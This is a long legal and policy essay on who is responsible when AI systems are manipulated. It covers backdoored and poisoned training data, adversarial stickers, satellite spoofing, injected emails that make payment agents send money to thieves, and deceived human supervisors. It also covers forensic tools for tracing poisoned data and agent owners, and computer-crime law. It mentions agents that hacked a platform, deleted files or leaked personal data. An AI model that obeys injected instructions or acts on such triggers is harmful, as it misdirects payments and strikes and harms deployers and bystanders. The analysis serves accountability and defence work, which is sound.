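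The experts wrote these cases with hackers in mind and do not define hacking, so applying the cases to a sticker or a poisoned dataset extends them. A backdoor that makes a drone fire on its owner's tanks fits the case where the attacker chooses the target well. General poisoning rarely does more than make harm foreseeable, and often does not do even that, because the poisoner may not know where the army will use the system.

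Duration is harder to apply to poisoned data, because a backdoor may sit in a weapon for two years and operate for only two seconds. Kwik asks whether someone who corrupts training data is in control throughout the system's life. The word "exercised" in the rule suggests that they are not. While the backdoor is dormant, the army gives the orders and the weapon carries them out, so it would be odd to hold the manipulator responsible for an ordinary strike that the trigger did not affect.

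The commentary also concedes that when two enemies fight for control of a weapon and it crashes and harms civilians, it may be impossible to hold either responsible. CCDCOE's *Scenario 27*, a legal exercise from the NATO-accredited cyber defence centre in Tallinn, works through such a case. State A fires a missile at a military target in State B, whose hackers try to seize its guidance system. As the two sides struggle for control, the missile falls on a neighbourhood in B with no sign of a military target. Investigators cannot establish who was in control at the last moment when either side could have prevented the harm.

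CCDCOE argues that State B still bears at least some responsibility if it could predict that its hacking would put its own civilians at greater risk and went ahead anyway. State A may also have failed to take a feasible precaution if it left the missile open to intrusion, although CCDCOE acknowledges that states have not clearly accepted such a duty. This approach is more useful than asking whose command arrived last, because investigators may never be able to reconstruct what happened in the final second of a missile's flight but can find out what each side knew and did beforehand.

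In another version, faulty intelligence has already led A to aim its missile at a civilian neighbourhood. B believes the missile is heading for a military target and nudges it towards the same neighbourhood to accuse A of a war crime. The nudge may have made little difference to the number of deaths, but CCDCOE still treats B's hack as the cause of the harm and finds that B violated its own people's right to life. A manipulator can therefore be responsible for harm even if it changed the result very little.

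### The parry

William Boothby, a specialist in weapons law, uses the term "parry" for interference that turns violence away from its intended object without choosing a new one. According to Kwik, Boothby thinks a defender who parries does not take on the duties of the attacking side, because he is not steering the munition to use it as his own weapon. Sending a missile back towards the state that fired it is different, because the defender chooses its new direction. *The redirection of attacks by defending forces* (van Benthem, 2021) examines this case.

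During the Second World War, the British fed Germany false intelligence reports that led it to bomb civilian neighbourhoods by mistake. Kwik presumes that they wanted to draw the bombs away from military targets, not to destroy British homes. This was a parry if the British had no idea where the bombs would fall instead, but the more exactly they could predict the location, the harder it is to say they merely deflected the bombs.

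Satellite navigation makes such predictions easy. If a missile steers entirely by satellite and a spoofer makes it calculate a position 600 metres east of its true one, it will come down 600 metres west of its target. A defender who doesn't know the target has only diverted the missile. If he knows that it is aimed at his barracks and that a housing estate lies 600 metres to the west, he has effectively chosen the estate as the new target, even if he only wanted to save the barracks. The signal is the same in both cases, and Boothby himself concedes that distinctions based on intent will be difficult to prove.

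### Red carpets and radio orders

Kwik explains backdoors with an imaginary squad of soldiers sent to seize an insurgent leader. The soldiers break into a foyer with a red carpet and run straight to the middle without looking around, and bodyguards standing in plain sight along the walls shoot them dead. Insurgents had secretly added a lesson to the squad's training that taught them to always rush to the centre of a red-carpeted room. Their commander could not have known about it, because none of their earlier missions had involved a red carpet.

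The insurgents chose the behaviour, and by choosing the carpet as the trigger they also chose the place. They could rely on the result, but probably only once, since survivors would report what had happened. Their control lasted a few seconds. The commander decided to raid the building, chose the squad and could have called off the mission at any point before the door opened. Under the Oslo Manual's approach, the insurgents would be responsible for the rush and the commander for the raid. If the hidden behaviour had been to shoot everyone in a red-carpeted room, and a family had been there, the insurgents would have chosen a category of victims without knowing who any of them would be.

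Kwik acknowledges that the comparison fails on one point. Real soldiers would have asked their instructor why red carpets mattered, but a model in training does not ask about a strange example, so the manipulator never has to justify it to anyone.

Paul Scharre, an American defence analyst, describes the opposite case, in which a crew receives a radio order to attack friendly forces. The crew might easily dismiss it as a clumsy enemy trick. Kwik adds that if a tank crew obeyed and killed one of their own soldiers and several people at a market, we would blame the crew's stupidity before we blamed the enemy for failing to take precautions. The sender chose the outcome and the moment, but could hardly rely on success, because a sensible crew may refuse the order.

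Now suppose the order arrives in the commander's cloned voice with the correct code words. A sensible crew might well obey, so the sender has much more control than before. His control depends on how well the deception would work on a reasonably careful recipient. A pattern that no human can see is more like this forged order, since nobody on the deployer's side had a chance to reject it.

Software agents fall between the two examples. An injected instruction is an order from a stranger, and a good model refuses most such orders. A company that puts a very gullible agent in charge of its payments is like a commander who puts a very gullible crew in a tank. But the company's carelessness does not make the manipulator innocent. Even the person who sent the clumsy radio order wanted the soldiers dead, and both he and the crew could be partly to blame.

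### Whether a compromised system is still autonomous

Adewumi, Alkhaled and colleagues (2025), in *AI Must not be Fully Autonomous*, include poisoning and backdoors among their reasons for human oversight. They suggest that an AI system compromised in this way is arguably not autonomous, because an outside influence has entered it. If so, a deployer might argue that the manipulator was operating the machine by remote control.

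The suggestion that outside influence cancels a system's autonomy relies on a philosophical sense of the word, in which an autonomous agent sets its own goals. But Adewumi and colleagues also describe autonomy as a matter of degree and note that genes and surroundings influence human goals too. Every trained model is the product of outside influence, most of it from the developer, so if any such influence cancelled autonomy, no trained system would ever have been autonomous. They also set out three levels of autonomy. At the lowest, a system only pursues objectives that somebody else has set, so replacing the deployer's objective with the manipulator's would leave it at the same level.

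Engineers and military lawyers usually use "autonomous" in a more modest sense. In *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk* (2016), a report for the Center for a New American Security, Scharre describes the essence of autonomy as delegating to a machine a task that a person used to do. The van that misreads the doctored sign still drives itself, and a backdoored drone still flies, balances and aims without help after it detects the trigger. These systems remain autonomous, but they no longer reliably do what the deployer delegated to them. Calling them "not autonomous" would hide the fact that the deployer chose to delegate the task and decided how much of it to delegate.

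### The deceived supervisor

Many deployers keep a person "in the loop", who must approve each serious action, or "on the loop", who watches and can step in. Kwik mentions that a manipulator could distort such an operator's picture of the battlefield until he approves a strike on his own side's compound. The operator could still refuse, but he would lack the information that would give him a reason to.

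The argument about fraudulent supplier emails applies to people as well as to agents. If a real enemy position and a friendly compound look identical on the screen, no amount of training or time will let the operator tell them apart.

An operator can more easily catch a manipulation that fools the model but not a human eye. If a turtle is patterned so that the model classifies it as a rifle, an operator who sees the camera picture can tell that it is a turtle, but one who sees only a red symbol marked "rifle" can't. A false satellite position is harder to catch, because the map may look normal while showing the drone on the wrong side of a border. The operator then needs a source the manipulator hasn't touched, such as a soldier who can see the drone.

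Approval also covers only the actions that the system proposes. If enemy soldiers wear a pattern that makes them undetectable to the software, the operator receives no request about them. He could judge every request correctly and still lose his base. A supervisor on the loop might notice the soldiers on raw video, if he has time to watch it. The Oslo Manual points out that one person who oversees many weapons at once may be unable to check them properly.

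A deceived supervisor mostly keeps the forms of control that don't depend on the screen. He can keep the weapon inside a fixed area, limit how long it operates, require a second source before a strike, or switch it off when reports from the ground contradict the display. Much of this depends on decisions other people made earlier. ARI's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026), an American policy paper, argues that vulnerability to manipulation is a design problem rather than an operator's problem, and that the conditions for meaningful oversight are largely fixed once a system is in the field. ARI therefore wants Congress to require certification before the military awards a contract. An operator whose display has no raw video can't add it during an attack, so it makes little sense to treat his approval as proof that a human was fully in control.

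### The responsibility gap, and a culprit out of reach

Philosophers wrote about blame for autonomous machines long before anyone poisoned a large language model. In *The responsibility gap*, Andreas Matthias (2004) argued that nobody can fairly be held responsible for some actions of machines that learn from experience. Matthias reasoned that people are responsible for a machine only if they can know and control what it will do, and that its maker and operator gradually lose that ability as it learns.

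Robert Sparrow (2007) applied a similar argument to weapons in *Killer Robots*. He imagined an autonomous aircraft that deliberately bombs soldiers who are trying to surrender. The programmers could not predict the decision and may have warned of the risk. The commander did not choose the target. Punishing the aircraft would be pointless, because it cannot suffer. Sparrow held that a just war requires somebody to be answerable for such deaths, so he considered using these weapons unethical.

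If an enemy engineer had poisoned the aircraft's training data so that it would classify a white flag as a weapon, the programmers and the commander would be no better able to predict the bombing than in Sparrow's original case. But the engineer would have planned it, and she would be culpable. Holding her liable may still be difficult in practice, because she may be unknown, dead, penniless or protected by a government that won't hand her over. Better evidence or an extradition treaty could solve this problem, but neither would help in Sparrow's case.

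The contrast is less sharp when the manipulator has little control. A student who posts nonsense online to annoy AI companies has done something wrong, but he is hardly to blame for a crash that his posts help cause three years later in a vehicle he has never heard of. The harm goes far beyond anything he intended or could have predicted, so part of Matthias's responsibility gap returns.

Identifying the person who corrupted the data doesn't clear everyone else of responsibility. The programmers in Sparrow's example could say that the aircraft's decision was unforeseeable, but it is harder for a developer to say that about manipulation in general. A United Nations group of government experts agreed in a 2018 report, quoted by Liivoja and Väljataga, that states developing autonomous weapons must consider safeguards, including "cyber security against hacking or data spoofing".

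All of this assumes that investigators know someone manipulated the system. Sparrow's aircraft would drop the same bombs whether an enemy had poisoned its data or it had learned badly, so the families of the dead would not know whether there was a manipulator to look for.

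## Tracing the corrupted data and proving who supplied it

Before the families in Sparrow's example could accuse an enemy engineer, investigators would have to find out which data made the aircraft drop its bombs, how that data got into the system, who put it there, and who that person was working for.

Tracing corrupted data to its source may not identify the person who supplied it, and identifying that person may not show whether they were working for someone else. Suppose an agent that pays invoices sends $20,000 to a thief. Investigators find the sentence that caused the payment in an email from a real supplier's mailbox, but somebody had broken into that mailbox. The mail server's log shows which computer logged in, but not who was using it. Even if the police find the intruder, they may not know whether she was working alone, for a gang or for a rival company.

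### Finding poisoned training data

Training blends the influence of every example into the same parameters, so no log connects a wrong answer to the examples behind it. Influence functions, a statistical technique, can estimate how much each example contributed. *Poison Forensics* (Shan, Bhagoji and colleagues, 2021) tested them on a small image classifier with a backdoor. Less than 69% of the examples the method flagged were poisoned (its precision), and it flagged less than 69% of the poisoned examples (its recall). With a larger set of images, the calculation had not finished after 15 days on four graphics processors.

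Shan and colleagues blame the poor accuracy on the fact that poison works as a group, so each example contributes too little to measure. Their own method looks for groups:

1. The investigator supplies the model, its training data, and the input that went wrong with the wrong answer it produced.
2. Software sorts the training examples into groups by their effect on the parameters.
3. It makes the model approximately forget one group, then checks whether the model still gives the wrong answer.
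4. If so, that group was innocent, and the software discards it. It repeats the process until only the examples responsible remain.

In one experiment, the backdoored model's loss on the wrong answer was 0.09 (about 91% confidence). Forgetting an innocent group lowered the loss to 0.02 (98% confidence), while forgetting the poisoned group raised it to 6.91 (about 0.1% confidence). Across all attacks tested, on images and on malware detection, precision was at least 98.4% and recall at least 96.8%.

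The method can also help show whether an error came from a poisoned model or a doctored sign. The researchers tested it on errors caused by inputs altered after training and on ordinary mistakes, and it never traced either kind to the training data.

The tool needs the complete training set, which the van's maker may never have had if it bought the camera software from another firm. The models in the experiments were far smaller than commercial language models. Even at 98.4% precision, 16 of every 1,000 flagged examples are clean. Shan and colleagues warn that a manipulator could stage an incident so that the tool's results point to an honest data supplier. They want reliable provenance records and a human check before anyone makes an accusation.

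In federated learning, many participants train a shared model on their own devices and send the developer only the resulting changes to the model, so the developer never sees the training examples. *Tracing Back the Malicious Clients in Poisoning Attacks to Federated Learning* (Jia, Fang and colleagues, 2025) proposes a tool that looks for the malicious participants instead. Finding one brings investigators closer to the person responsible, although the participant may be a phone that someone else has hacked.

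### Finding the text that misled an agent

Injected text is easier to trace than poisoned training data if the agent's software has saved the context. An investigator can remove one passage at a time and measure how much less likely the model is to produce the same output. *TracLLM* (2025) includes this technique and applies it to passages of 100 words. The technique can miss the injected text when two passages would each have produced the output alone, because removing either one changes little.

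*AttnTrace* (Wang, Geng and colleagues, 2025) uses the model's attention weights, the internal numbers that control how strongly each earlier token influences the next one. It scores each passage by its most influential tokens and repeats the test on random selections of passages, so that two malicious passages compete for attention less often. On one dataset, it found injected instructions with 95% precision and recall in about ten seconds per case, compared with 80% and more than a hundred seconds for TracLLM.

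An outsider cannot see the attention weights of a commercial model. The researchers suggest running the test on an open model instead, but this shows only which passage influenced the substitute, and an opposing expert would point that out. Asking the original model which text it relied on is worse, because the injected text can include an instruction to name a different passage.

The result also depends on what the investigator asks. *Auditing Agent Actions through Query-Conditioned Attribution* (2026) gives the example of an agent that acts on a reservation. One part of its history explains why it chose the tool it used, while another explains where it got the reservation number. In the invoice case, the user's request explains why the agent made a payment, and the email explains why the money went to the thief.

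Identifying the corrupted passage may not reveal how it entered the system. *Backtracking Agent Applications Security Incidents* (Cai, Kim and Liu, 2026) describes a research assistant that used web pages and a document collection, and gave a user false information. Its log was enough to rule out a model error and manipulated web pages, which left the document collection. But the log did not record which code had loaded the bad document. The program contained 1,895 places where outside content might have entered, and clues from the log reduced these only to 1,518. Checking them by hand would have taken hours.

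Cai and colleagues built a tool that links such places to what the agent was doing at the time, such as searching its documents. In eight staged incidents on five programs, an analyst using the tool found the correct entry point every time. With good logs, an analyst can then find the exact file to delete, but not who planted it. The tool covers only programs that follow a fixed sequence of steps, which excludes agents like OpenClaw, whose model determines the next step.

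### What vehicle recorders and agent logs keep

After an ordinary break-in, investigators start from the damage and work backwards through recorded links between files, programs and users, as *Rising From the Ashes* (2026) describes. *SherAgent* (2026) points out that many such methods stall when a record is missing.

Most new cars carry an event data recorder, which saves speed, braking and similar measurements from the last few seconds before a crash. United Nations rules for automated lane-keeping require another recorder, which logs when the system was driving and when it prompted a human to take over. These records could show that the courier company's van entered the junction under its own control without braking, but not what the stop sign looked like.

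Only the camera images could show what was on the sign, and cameras produce so much data that a vehicle usually overwrites most of it. The vehicle may save the last few seconds of images before a heavy impact, but a collision with a cyclist may be too light to trigger this. If the manipulator peels off his stickers before the police arrive, and the van has overwritten its images, nobody may ever learn what the sign looked like. After satellite spoofing, even a complete position log can mislead investigators, because it records the false positions. They would need the receiver's raw measurements, such as signal strength and timing, or an independent record of where the vehicle was.

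Text takes up far less space than video, so an agent's software could easily save everything the agent reads. Cai and colleagues explain that it often doesn't because developers fail to foresee which details an investigator will need, or switch off detailed logging to save time or protect privacy. A log can also contain a reference without the content it points to. In the constitution case from *Agents of Chaos*, a log of the link would be of little use unless somebody had saved the linked text as it stood at the time.

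The European Union's AI Act will require automatic logs for high-risk systems such as credit scoring, but Mahale (2026), in *Causal Attribution for Agentic Decisions*, finds that it specifies the minimum these logs must contain only for remote biometric identification. Providers must keep technical documentation for ten years but logs for only six months, unless other rules require longer. A backdoor that lies dormant for two years could therefore outlast the records of how it got there. The EU has also postponed the logging duty for these systems from August 2026 to December 2027. Providers must already investigate serious incidents, even though the Act does not yet require them to keep logs. Until they inform the authorities, they may not alter the system in a way that could affect later findings about the cause of the incident.

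### From an agent to its owner

Sometimes the victim can see what an agent did but not whose agent it was. In 2026, an OpenAI agent broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Hugging Face detected the intrusion, but the traffic did not show that the agent was OpenAI's. The two companies made the connection only when they brought their separate investigations together.

Chocron, Gressel and colleagues (2026), in *Who Owns This Agent?*, cite this case and propose a way to trace such agents. Most capable agents run on a model hosted by a vendor, which logs each request under a customer account. The victim can see the agent's actions but not the account, while the vendor can see the account but not the actions. The proposed method connects the two:

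1. An authorised body, such as the police, places distinctive content where the agent will read it and notes the time.
2. The agent passes this content to its model, so it ends up in the vendor's log.
3. The authority tells the vendor what to look for and when.
4. The vendor searches the sessions active at that time and finds the matching account.

If the agent's owner is not trying to hide, a made-up reference number is enough, as long as it survives the agent's ordinary processing of what it reads. A malicious owner could have software reword everything before the model reads it, so the researchers also tested combinations of less obvious features, such as a caller's mood and way of speaking. They picked five features at random from a larger list and counted a match if the vendor's software detected at least three or four of them. The first three columns of figures show how often the software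 found the marked session.

| Setting | No evasion | Owner rewords everything | Owner knows the list and rewrites those features | Unmarked sessions wrongly matched |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web pages | 96.9% | 96.2% | 93.9% | 10.6% |
| Conversations | 96.4% | 83.1% | 19.2% | 1.5% |
| Hacking exercises | 96.4% | 92.9% | 71.4% | 3.6% |

The last column matters most to anyone facing an accusation. If 10,000 unrelated conversations were active at the time, a false-match rate of 1.5% would flag 150 innocent conversations along with the guilty one. With nine features and a stricter threshold, the rate fell to 0.2%, or 20 innocent conversations, but the vendor found only 79% of marked conversations. Chocron and colleagues therefore treat the result as a list of candidates for review. The conversations were synthetic, and the false-match rate for hacking came from only 150 sessions.

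The method doesn't work on agents whose owners run the model themselves. It also needs fresh contact with the agent, so it cannot trace one that has already stopped. It identifies only an account, which the customer may have opened with a false name or a stolen card.

Even a correct match may identify another victim. If someone hijacked the agent through an email, its owner did not corrupt anything. But the owner's logs may contain the email, so investigators can continue the trace from there.

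### The probability that the input caused the harm

If investigators have a saved copy of everything in the invoice agent's context just before it paid the thief, they can restart the agent from that point many times, with and without the suspect email, and compare the results. *Causal Agent Replay* (Shah, 2026) proposes tests of this kind because simpler methods work badly. In one benchmark, even the best method of using language models to read the logs of failed tasks identified the faulty step only about 14% of the time.

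Say the agent pays the thief in 60% of reruns with the email and 2% without it. The estimated probability that the email caused the payment is

(0.60 − 0.02) / 0.60 ≈ 0.97

Of every 60 reruns in which the agent read the email and paid the thief, about two would have ended in the same payment without the email. This assumes that the email never prevents a payment to the thief that the agent would otherwise have made. If it sometimes does, the number is lower than two, and the email caused more than 97% of the payments.

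The party accused of sending the email could dispute the number in several ways, starting with the sample size. With 100 reruns of each kind, the true rates could plausibly be as low as 50% with the email and as high as 7% without it, which would reduce the estimate to 86%.

It could also argue that the reruns do not reproduce the original system, because the vendor may have updated the model since. Shah notes that the outputs of hosted models vary even at settings meant to remove randomness, so he measures how often a rerun repeats the original action. His tests used simulated cases with known answers, and tools that had no real effects.

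The estimate depends on what "without the email" means. Investigators could delete the email or replace it with something harmless, as *ExpGuard* (2026) does when it reruns agents from the same saved point with their stored experience neutralised. If the agent still paid the thief in 15% of reruns with a harmless replacement, the estimate would fall to 75%.

The score is not a share of the blame when an attack has more than one cause. If the thief needed both the email and a false note in the agent's memory, removing either one would prevent the payment, so each would score about 97%. To divide responsibility, Shah uses the Shapley value, which averages each factor's contribution over all combinations of the others and here gives each about half. The score can also understate a cause's role. If two emails would each have been enough, removing one might lower the rate only from 60% to 58%.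 Each email would then score about 3%, and both guilty senders could claim that theirs made almost no difference.

Experts can also disagree about which step to blame. Mahale simulated a simple agent in which one step retrieved information and a later step usually acted on it. Shah's rule selects the last step at which a fresh decision could still have changed the outcome, which was the later step in all 60 runs. Mahale's measure selects the step whose own choice made the biggest difference, which was the retrieval step in 52 of them. Mahale considers both answers defensible. In the invoice case, the sender's lawyer would probably prefer Shah's rule, which points to the agent's decision to pay, and the company's lawyer would probably prefer Mahale's measure, which points to the email.

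If the van stored its camera images, investigators could digitally remove the stickers and run the images through the van's software again.

Reruns can address only factual causation, or whether the harm would have happened without the conduct. Nuno Marques, a researcher in law and cybersecurity, distinguishes this on the International Law Blog from legal causation, or whether the connection is direct and foreseeable enough to justify responsibility.

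### Proof in civil courts, in criminal courts and between states

Civil courts in common-law countries such as England and the United States generally ask whether a claim is more likely true than not. A 97% probability of causation meets that standard if the judge accepts the assumptions behind it. In lawsuits over toxic substances, some American courts have accepted evidence that exposure at least doubled the risk, which by the same formula gives a probability of at least 50%. Many courts in continental Europe instead require the judge to be convinced, which is a higher standard on paper. However, European rules make it easier for victims to prove their claims in some product cases.

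The evidence is usually weakest on the later questions. Suppose it makes it 97% likely that the email caused the payment, 70% likely that a particular woman sent it, and 60% likely that she was working for a rival company. If the three are independent, the chance that all are true is 0.97 × 0.7 × 0.6, or about 41%. Common-law courts usually apply the standard of proof to each element separately, so the victim could still win against the company. Legal scholars have argued for decades about whether courts should do this.

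A criminal conviction requires proof beyond reasonable doubt, which judges generally refuse to express as a percentage. The prosecutor has to prove who sent the email and usually what she intended, and reruns of the agent are no evidence of either. If a vendor's search matched the suspect's account along with 20 innocent ones, that would justify further investigation but not a conviction. Drafts of the email on the suspect's laptop would be much stronger evidence, because they could show both that she wrote it and what she wanted it to do.

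The International Court of Justice, which hears disputes between states, has no single standard of proof, but it requires more certainty for graver accusations. The *Corfu Channel* case of 1949 arose after British warships struck mines in Albanian waters. The court never established who laid the mines, but it held Albania responsible because Albania must have known about them and had not warned the ships. Since Albania controlled the area and Britain could not investigate freely there, the court allowed Britain to rely on circumstantial evidence, provided that the evidence left no room for reasonable doubt.

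The United States failed to meet the burden of proof in the *Oil Platforms* case of 2003. It argued that Iran had laid a mine that damaged an American frigate, and showed that other mines in the area had serial numbers matching those of known Iranian mines. The court called this "highly suggestive, but not conclusive". A state that traced poisoned data to a foreign ministry's usual servers or software could fail for the same reason, especially since a manipulator can copy another group's methods to shift the blame.

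## Criminal liability of the person who corrupts the data

A prosecutor who can prove who put the stickers on the stop sign still needs an offence to charge him with. Vandalism fits, but it seldom brings a heavy sentence. In "Is Tricking a Robot Hacking?", Calo and colleagues examined whether such conduct counts as hacking, a much more serious crime. They applied the main US hacking statute, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1986, to hypothetical cases.

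### A stop sign and a painted face

*Title 18 § 1030* of the U.S. Code contains two offences that might apply. The access offence covers anyone who intentionally accesses a computer without authorisation, or exceeds authorised access, and thereby obtains information. The damage offence covers anyone who knowingly causes "the transmission of a program, information, code, or command" and thereby intentionally damages a protected computer without authorisation. Courts treat nearly every computer that connects to the internet as protected, so the van's computer would qualify.

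The man with the stickers committed no access offence, because he never entered the van's computer or took information from it. The damage offence doesn't require entry, but each of its elements is open to argument.

Calo and colleagues think it feels like a stretch to say that a sign transmits information when it reflects light into a camera, though a prosecutor could argue that it does. Someone who spoofs a navigation receiver or fires a laser at a lidar sends an actual signal, as the defendant did in *Mitra*, the police-radio case. The best fit among their examples is a violent man who buys a local television advertisement and hides in it a sound that no person would recognise as speech. His former partner's voice assistant treats the sound as a command and posts her location on social media.

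Damage is harder to prove. The Act defines it as impairment of the integrity or availability of data, a program, a system or information. *Legal Risks of Adversarial Machine Learning Research* (Siva Kumar, Penney and colleagues, 2020) considers a customer who sends misleading pictures to an online image-recognition service, such as abnormal X-rays with noise added so that the model classifies them as normal. The paper concludes that this probably causes no damage, because it doesn't destroy, corrupt or delete anything. By the same reasoning, the stickers don't damage the van's computer, which will read the next clean sign correctly. A prosecutor could answer that many cars store the signs they detect, so the stickers leave a false record in the car's memory. The prosecutor could also cite a case in which a court found damage because floods of calls and emails had reduced a company's ability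 to use its systems.

The damage must also be unauthorised. The defence would argue that the carmaker built the camera to read whatever signs it passes, just as the voice assistant's maker built it to obey voices. The prosecution would reply that nobody agreed to this particular input.

Finally, the man must have intended to damage the computer, but under the Act he need only have been reckless about causing serious bodily injury or death. The maximum sentence is 20 years in prison if he caused serious bodily injury, and life if he caused a death.

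In another of Calo and colleagues' cases, a shoplifter wears make-up that makes a shop's face-recognition cameras identify her as somebody else, although customers and staff still see her as she is. Unlike the man who altered the sign, she has a right to make her alteration, and she causes a financial loss rather than a broken leg. But the Act's definitions of transmission and damage do not depend on either difference. For government computers used in national security, the Act does not require a financial loss or an injury. So if using the stickers counted as hacking, wearing such make-up to avoid recognition by airport security cameras might count too.

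### Gates up or down

In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court narrowed the access offence. A Georgia police sergeant had searched a police database for a licence plate in return for about $5,000, in an FBI sting. He used his own valid login, but his department allowed searches only for police work. The Court held that he had not committed the offence, because it covers only entry to a computer system, or a part of it such as a folder, that is off limits to the person. If he is allowed to enter, his motive makes no difference.

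The decision did not interpret the damage offence, so it does not change the argument about transmission. But the Supreme Court described the Act's definitions of damage and loss as focused on technological harms, such as corrupted files, which helps the man with the stickers.

An employee who has permission to edit a company's dataset and deliberately adds mislabelled stop signs probably doesn't commit the access offence, because, unlike an outsider who breaks in, he was allowed to access the data. He may still be guilty of the damage offence, which, as Siva Kumar and colleagues point out, applies equally to insiders and outsiders. He has sent false data to his employer's computer and impaired the integrity of the dataset, which fits the definition of damage much better than making a system misread a sign does.

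In a footnote in *Van Buren*, the Court declined to decide whether only technical barriers can make access to a computer unauthorized, according to an analysis in Lawfare. The American Constitution Society's *The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act After Van Buren* mentions continuing uncertainty about terms of service and letters ordering someone to stay out. If a developer wrote to a prankster to ban him from its public labelling project, and he continued to label skateboarders as risk-averse, a court would have to decide whether the letter made his access unauthorized.

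### Who enters when an agent does the work

On 4 August 2026, the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states, decided *Amazon.com Services, LLC v. Perplexity AI, Inc* (2026), a case about Comet, a web browser with an AI assistant that can shop for its user. The assistant sends pictures of the user's screen to Perplexity's servers, which reply with instructions for navigating the site. Amazon had told Perplexity to keep the assistant out of its shop, and a lower court had ordered Perplexity to do so.

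The appeals court lifted that order because Amazon was unlikely to prove that Perplexity had accessed its computers. The Act punishes "whoever" accesses a computer, which means a person. The assistant is only a tool, so the user was the one who entered Amazon's site. Perplexity's servers never communicated with Amazon's, and receiving pictures and sending instructions did not by themselves amount to entry. The court also relied on the rule of lenity, under which judges resolve real ambiguity in a criminal statute in the defendant's favour. It worried that Amazon's reading of the Act could turn ordinary customers into accomplices.

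The court limited its ruling to the facts before it and left other kinds of claim open. McCarthy welcomed the decision in *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon* (2026) but thought Perplexity might still face other legal trouble. In comments on the same post, the law professor Eric Goldman expected courts to look more closely at what providers do to help their users, with no clear line at which a provider becomes the one acting. A trade association complained of "profound uncertainty" about when an agent's operator is responsible for the agent's acts, according to a summary of its brief in MLex's *Software group backs rehearing in Amazon case against Perplexity AI* (2026). The court left its decision in place in September, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026). The case now returns to the lower court.

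Nobody had hijacked Comet, so the decision does not settle who accesses a computer when a stranger's hidden instruction sends an agent into it. If the agent is a tool, somebody must be using it. The user did not ask for the intrusion and so did not intentionally access anything. The only other candidate is the manipulator, and the Ninth Circuit expressly did not decide whether a company could control an agent closely enough to gain entry through it. The manipulator's lawyer would quote the passage about sending instructions. The prosecutor would answer that Perplexity's instructions carried out the user's wishes, while the manipulator's replaced them.

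Some of the incidents in *Agents of Chaos* would be easier to prosecute than others if they happened without permission. The researcher who copied the name of the agent Ash's owner got administrative access and had Ash delete its own files. This resembles using a stolen password, and the deletion is plainly damage. The stranger who received a social security number from the agent Jarvis had only asked for the email that contained it. A defendant could argue that an agent that gives documents to anyone who asks has no access restriction to bypass.

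When an injected email makes an agent pay a thief, a prosecutor may not need computer-crime law, because the thief has committed an ordinary fraud. England's Fraud Act 2006 covers false statements made to a machine that no human supervises, so the thief could not argue that no person was deceived.

### Poison on the manipulator's own website

Suppose a man fills his own website with false technical documents, hoping that a developer's program will collect them and that a model trained on them will give bad advice. He has not entered anyone else's computer. His server sent the pages only because the developer's program requested them, and the developer chose to train on them.

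Calo and colleagues make a similar argument for the teenagers who taught a lender's model that skateboarders are risk-averse. They compare the teenagers to the defendant in *United States v. Kane*, who found that pressing a certain series of buttons made a video poker machine declare him the winner. The court refused to treat this as hacking because he had not bypassed any security measure. The man with the website is in an even stronger position, since he never sent the developer anything and was never invited to contribute.

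His case is weaker if he deceives the collecting program, for instance by showing it pages that human visitors never see, or if he plants a backdoor to use later. Presenting the trigger would be a separate act against somebody else's computer, and the poisoned pages would help prove that he intended the result.

Artists do something very similar with Nightshade, a free tool from researchers at the University of Chicago that makes small changes to a picture. An image generator trained on enough of these pictures may draw a cat when someone asks for a dog. Nightshade's makers present it as a way to make unlicensed training more expensive. An artist who uses it and posts the results on her own page does what the man with the website does. If she also says openly that she wants to spoil the models of companies that take her work without paying, a prosecutor could prove her intent more easily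 than that of a prankster who says he was joking.

If publishing poisoned data counted as the damage offence, these artists would be among the easiest people to convict. That is a strong reason to read the Act as not covering publication on one's own site, whatever one thinks of copyright and AI training. Developers can protect themselves by buying licensed pictures or excluding sites that refuse permission.

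An artist's grievance over unlicensed use would not excuse every kind of data poisoning. English law has long made it a crime to set a spring gun with intent to kill or seriously injure, even if the victim is a trespasser. Likewise, someone who published doctored pictures of road signs, expecting them to make vans run over pedestrians, could not argue in defence that the carmaker had no licence to use them. But the charge would then be homicide or endangering life, which would not require treating publication as a form of hacking.

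### Laws against interference

Other countries define some computer crimes by interference instead of entry. The Budapest Convention on Cybercrime, a 2001 treaty, requires its members to criminalize illegal access, altering data "without right", and seriously hindering a computer by entering or altering data. A separate article on fraud covers someone who dishonestly gains money by entering data into a computer and causing another person a loss. The invoice email fits that description closely. Member states may still interpret "without right" narrowly, so publishing poisoned data may not be a crime in all of them.

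The table compares national offences that might reach a manipulator.

| Offence | Conduct | State of mind | Maximum prison term |
|---|---|---|---|
| US damage offence | Transmission that causes unauthorised damage to a protected computer | Intends the damage | 10 years for a first offence with certain harms, more for serious injury or death |
| UK Computer Misuse Act 1990, section 3 | Unauthorised act in relation to a computer | Knows it is unauthorised, and intends or is reckless about impairing a computer, a program or the reliability of data | 10 years |
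| Australian Criminal Code, section 477.2 | Unauthorised modification of data in a computer | Knows it is unauthorised, and is reckless about impairing data | 10 years |
| Road Traffic Act 1988, section 22A (England and Wales) | Interfering with a vehicle or traffic equipment where the danger would be obvious to a reasonable person | Intends the interference | 7 years |

The British and Australian computer offences can both be committed recklessly, and both refer to the reliability of data, which describes poisoning better than the American term "damage" does. In Australia, adding data counts as modifying it, and a person causes a modification if he substantially contributes to it. Someone who puts poisoned data on his own website contributes to what the developer stores. Prosecutors would still have to show that he knew he was not entitled to modify the developer's data, which is difficult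 when the developer fetched the pages itself.

Consent can have limits even when a computer is open to everyone. In a 2006 English case, a teenager sent about five million emails to the company that had dismissed him. He argued that anyone with a mail server consents to receiving email. The court held that this consent did not cover messages meant to disrupt the system. The same reasoning would probably apply to an email written to hijack the recipient's agent. It might also apply to comments planted on other people's web pages to poison a model, though the site and the model's developer would be different victims.

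The Computer Misuse Act also has a more serious offence for unauthorised acts that cause or risk serious damage to human welfare, with a possible life sentence where they endanger life. But putting a sticker on a sign may not be an act "in relation to a computer". The traffic offence avoids that problem because it covers the sign itself. A human driver might see no danger in a few small stickers, but a court deciding whether the danger was obvious must take into account anything the defendant knew. Someone who had tested the pattern on the same camera software would find it hard to claim that the danger wasn't obvious.

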